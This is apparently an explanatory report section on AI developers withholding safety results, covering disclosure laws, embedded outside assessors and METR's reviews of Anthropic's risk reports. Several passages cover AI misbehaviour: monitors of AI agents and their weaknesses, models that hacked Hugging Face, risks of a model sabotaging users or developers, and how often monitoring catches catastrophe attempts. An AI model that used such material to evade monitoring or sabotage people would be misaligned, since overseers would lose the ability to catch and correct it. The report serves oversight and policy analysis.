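Researchers could settle much of this if they could see hidden results, but they see only the ones that come out. Suppose a developer has 100 results and hides 24, the share withheld in the main example of Dye's model. If each hidden result has a 5% chance of ever surfacing, there is a 29% chance that none will. Someone who at first thought the developer was equally likely to have hidden 24 results or none would, if nothing leaked, still put the chance of hiding at 23%.

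Discovering why a developer hides results is even harder. In the earlier comparison, the developer that wanted less pressure and the sincere, less worried one differed almost entirely over scores that the public expected once in 80 tests. If 5% of hidden results surface, researchers would need about 1,600 tests to see one leak that distinguishes the two developers.

The hidden results that surface are also a biased sample. Suppose a developer hides 12 alarming results and 12 reassuring ones, and that each alarming result has a 10% chance of coming out while each reassuring one has a 1% chance. About ten in every eleven that surface will be alarming, so the developer will look as if it hides mainly bad news. Outside tests are biased too, because testers tend to announce successful break-ins more often than failed ones.

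A developer's lack of leaks would be stronger evidence that it wasn't hiding results if hidden results surfaced more often. If each hidden result had a one-in-eight chance of surfacing, a developer that hid 24 would have no leaks only 4% of the time. Nobody knows the actual chance for AI companies, because calculating it would require counting the results that stayed hidden.

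## How disclosure laws and outside assessors change the choice

Hidden results rarely become public by accident, so outsiders need either a legal right to see them or someone inside the company who can look. California, New York and the European Union have written rules on what developers must report. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were bringing in outside assessors.

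### What the rules require

California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, which can be in a system card, by the time they release a new model. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers report risks from using models internally in a confidential summary to a state office, normally every three months.

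The developer may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording on summaries and redactions, but allows larger fines for repeat violations. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

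Under the EU's rules, developers report far more detail, but most of it goes to officials. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for makers of the most advanced models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must send the EU's AI Office every evaluation result relevant to understanding the model's serious risks. It must also explain how it ran and scored each test and how it tried to draw out the model's abilities. The public gets a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

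| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees results | The public; a state office for internal use | The public; a state office for internal use | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary |
| Required detail | Summaries | Summaries | All relevant results, with random samples |
| Permitted redactions | For listed reasons, with an explanation | For listed reasons, with an explanation | To the AI Office, only those that national security law requires |
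| Largest fine in the text | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the code itself |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Available since July 2025 |
| Main change to the theory | Less doubt that a result exists | The same, with a higher cost of silence | No broad labels for officials |

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules. For models already on the market, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The state laws face a challenge from Washington. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that tells federal agencies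 to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The order doesn't repeal either law, but a successful challenge could.

### How the rules affect withholding

The state laws mainly reduce doubt about whether a result exists. A developer must publish a safety framework and summarise the results of the risk assessments it carries out under it, so a reader can check the system card against the framework. In the earlier example, developers withheld 24% of their results when the public thought there was a 90% chance that a result existed, and 9% when the public thought the chance was 99%. But the developer writes the framework, so it can leave out a test whose result it fears.

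California's fine alone would change much less. Suppose the most alarming result would cost a developer $50 million more than a harmless one, a tenth of the revenue of the smallest company with the full set of duties. A $1 million fine would then equal 0.02 of pressure on the earlier scale from 0 to 1. Even if the state caught every offender, the share of results withheld would fall only from 24% to 22%. A lawsuit from the attorney general would also add pressure over secrecy, and that pressure might hurt a company more than the fine.

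The laws make it harder to delay a card, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or to skip one by saying the model isn't "frontier", as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. SB 53 sets a deadline and defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, a definition that a developer can't reinterpret after a bad result. The right to redact also makes publishing less risky, because a developer can report that its model carried out an attack without explaining how.

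Developers can still use broad labels in both states. Neither law defines how detailed a summary must be, so a developer could probably report little more than that a model is "below our threshold", provided this wasn't materially misleading. The laws do strengthen commitment somewhat, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But the developer can still rewrite the framework after seeing its results, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and the state can then enforce only the new version.

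The EU code requires signatories to give officials at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, rather than only a label. If a model misbehaves in a fifth of its test runs, a developer that chose the samples could easily find five clean ones, but five random samples have a 67% chance of including at least one bad run. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 20 would raise the chance to 99%. Signatories must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when its abilities are fully drawn out. Bowen and colleagues found that most public reports lack this comparison.

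A company that does not want to hand over this material can decline to sign the code and instead show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. The code also does little to reduce strategic silence towards the public, because officials must keep most of what they learn confidential.

The rules are weakest for the unreleased models described to Mills by worried employees. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what a developer should disclose about the models it uses internally. They want developers to report, among other things, how long these models work without human direction and what share of changes to leading models' training is reviewed by a human expert. The public could get a high-level summary, while regulators and trusted third parties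 would see the more sensitive details.

### Assessors inside the companies

An assessor who works inside a company can look for results that no law specifies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the first such assessment, in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had hacked Hugging Face. The assessors couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse it, though the agents were often unreliable.

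Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company was giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets such as how much computing power it uses. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions it publishes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

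OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A report delayed by a few weeks could miss most of the public's attention, as a late system card could.

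### Redacting a secret and blocking a finding

A right to remove secrets affects the public's beliefs differently from a right to block a report. Suppose an assessor examines 1,000 developers whose danger scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 100 of its reports contain secrets unrelated to danger. If developers can block reports without giving a reason, they will block the 100 that contain secrets and, as in the earlier security example, another 216 because their scores are above 0.76. The public will expect a score of 0.76 whenever a report is missing.

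If developers can remove only the secrets, and the assessor still publishes its overall estimate, the public learns all 1,000 scores. A developer with a score of 0.85 can no longer hide it, and one with a score of 0.2 and a real secret no longer looks dangerous.

Redactions can also bias the evidence in a report. Suppose a report contains five reassuring findings and five alarming ones. If the company removes four for reasons unrelated to danger, about three of each will remain. If it removes four because they look bad, readers will see five reassuring findings and one alarming one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends that the assessor keep editorial control, so that a company can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable.

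Anthropic had a broader right in METR's 5 November assessment of its research speed. It could remove any non-public information, so most of the key evidence was missing, and Brinsa complained that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

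An assessor's verdict without evidence resembles the broad labels that developers publish, except that the assessor chose the label. If the assessor is independent, the developer is much less able to set a category's boundary where it suits the company.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic had previously shown METR material withheld from the public. METR read an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and METR (2026) summarized what the public version left out. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had read five passages missing from another public report and had asked the company more than two dozen questions.

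The clearest example of what such access can add is METR's October 2026 review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, of the misalignment section of Anthropic's later Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

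The reasons for judging a risk to be low matter because a model's limitations may not last. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model tries to cause a catastrophe, and that 1% of the attempts that escape monitoring would succeed. The risk is 0.01% if monitoring catches 90% of attempts and 0.04% if it catches only 60%. People who disagree about the monitoring can therefore still agree that the risk is low. But if a more capable model would succeed in half of its undetected attempts, the risk rises to 0.5% with the better monitoring and 2% with the worse.

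This is also a rare case in which an outsider saw both what a developer published and what it withheld, and the withheld examples were worse. One would expect this if Anthropic was trying to reduce pressure, but also if it was worried about security, because examples of monitoring failures could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid detection.

METR agreed with Anthropic's low estimate of the overall risk, but it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Its agreement should therefore reassure people only a little.

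### Whether staff can speak to assessors

Assessors rely on employees to tell them what to look for, so how a company treats those employees affects what assessors find. On 9 October 2026, about a month before it announced its embedded assessors, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both the company's account and the researchers'.

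The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the researchers mishandled information or OpenAI punished them for being candid. The effect on assessors could be similar either way, if the remaining staff aren't sure what they may say. If five employees know about an alarming result and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an assessor, the assessor has an 83% chance of hearing about it. If caution lowers each employee's chance to 10%, the assessor's chance falls to 41%.

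SB 53 gives such employees only partial protection. It forbids retaliation against safety staff who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger or has broken the law. It doesn't list outside assessors among those who can receive a protected report. OpenAI's agreements with assessors could fill this gap by stating what staff may tell assessors and protecting staff who share that information.

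### Capture, security and effort

An assessor may be too close to the company to judge it fairly. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close ties to Anthropic, and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

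If METR does lean towards Anthropic, its criticism is more trustworthy than its reassurance. Suppose half of companies' monitoring systems are weak, and a friendly assessor criticises 40% of the weak ones and none of the sound ones. Its criticism would always be right, but 38% of the systems it approved would be weak. On this reasoning, METR's low opinion of Anthropic's monitoring deserves more weight than its agreement that the risk was low.

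SE Gyges points out that Anthropic could end METR's access. People would notice, though, and would probably infer bad news, so the company has a reason to let METR stay. It would risk less by quietly narrowing what METR can examine, unless METR reported the change.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, worry that companies will shop around for favourable auditors. They recommend standard terms, disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods before anyone moves between a company and its auditor. If OpenAI's four assessors all publish, shopping around becomes harder because OpenAI can't show only the most favourable report. But OpenAI has to agree to each assessor's scope, so it could prevent all of them from examining a particular problem.

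Developers also worry about security, because an assessor with an employee's access could leak the same secrets an employee could. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that having assessors work on site is safer than sending sensitive material out, and suggests supervising them and limiting what they can take away. It acknowledges that companies may also fear the reputational and legal consequences of what assessors find. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues admit that redacted summaries can't stop regulators from being alarmed by a company's practices. That is bad for the company, but regulators need to be able to discover such practices.

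Companies that face several rules and assessors can also have to repeat work. Illinois's SB 315 will add a yearly independent audit of large developers. The other rules allow some reuse. California and New York accept a system card as the required report, and the EU code lets companies refer to reports they have already filed. The effort can also be small compared with the benefit. METR's first assessment at Anthropic took one person three weeks, though continuous assessment of several companies would need many more people than METR's six-person team.

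### Readers who misunderstand the findings

Independent findings can still mislead the public. A journalist could accurately report in a headline that METR agreed the risk was low, or that it found Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate". Someone who saw only the first headline might conclude that the monitoring was good.

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers their scope, reasoning and level of assurance. They propose four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, which isn't yet feasible, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Standardized reports would help journalists and officials explain how far to trust a reassuring verdict, but most people would still see only the verdict.

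### Whether companies act on outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) looked for public evidence that companies respond to what outside evaluators find. It covered 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. It found that 179 of these met its criteria for a significant risk, and that 154 of those 179 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

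Companies may have ignored fewer than 86% of the risks, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. How many they fixed is unknown because companies don't have to report this.

Governments rarely took binding action either. In a wider group of 211 adverse findings, the Belfer Center documented policy effects for 40, and only one involved binding action. If developers withhold results mainly because they fear restriction, they may be overestimating that risk, at least for findings like these. Criticism and lost customers could still deter them from publishing, and the study didn't measure either.

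Published findings may therefore put less pressure on companies than the disclosure models assume. Companies would then also have little reason to fix the problems assessors find. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, like those that food, drug and transport regulators have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that developers publish which of an assessor's recommendations they will adopt, and that serious unresolved concerns go to the developer's board.
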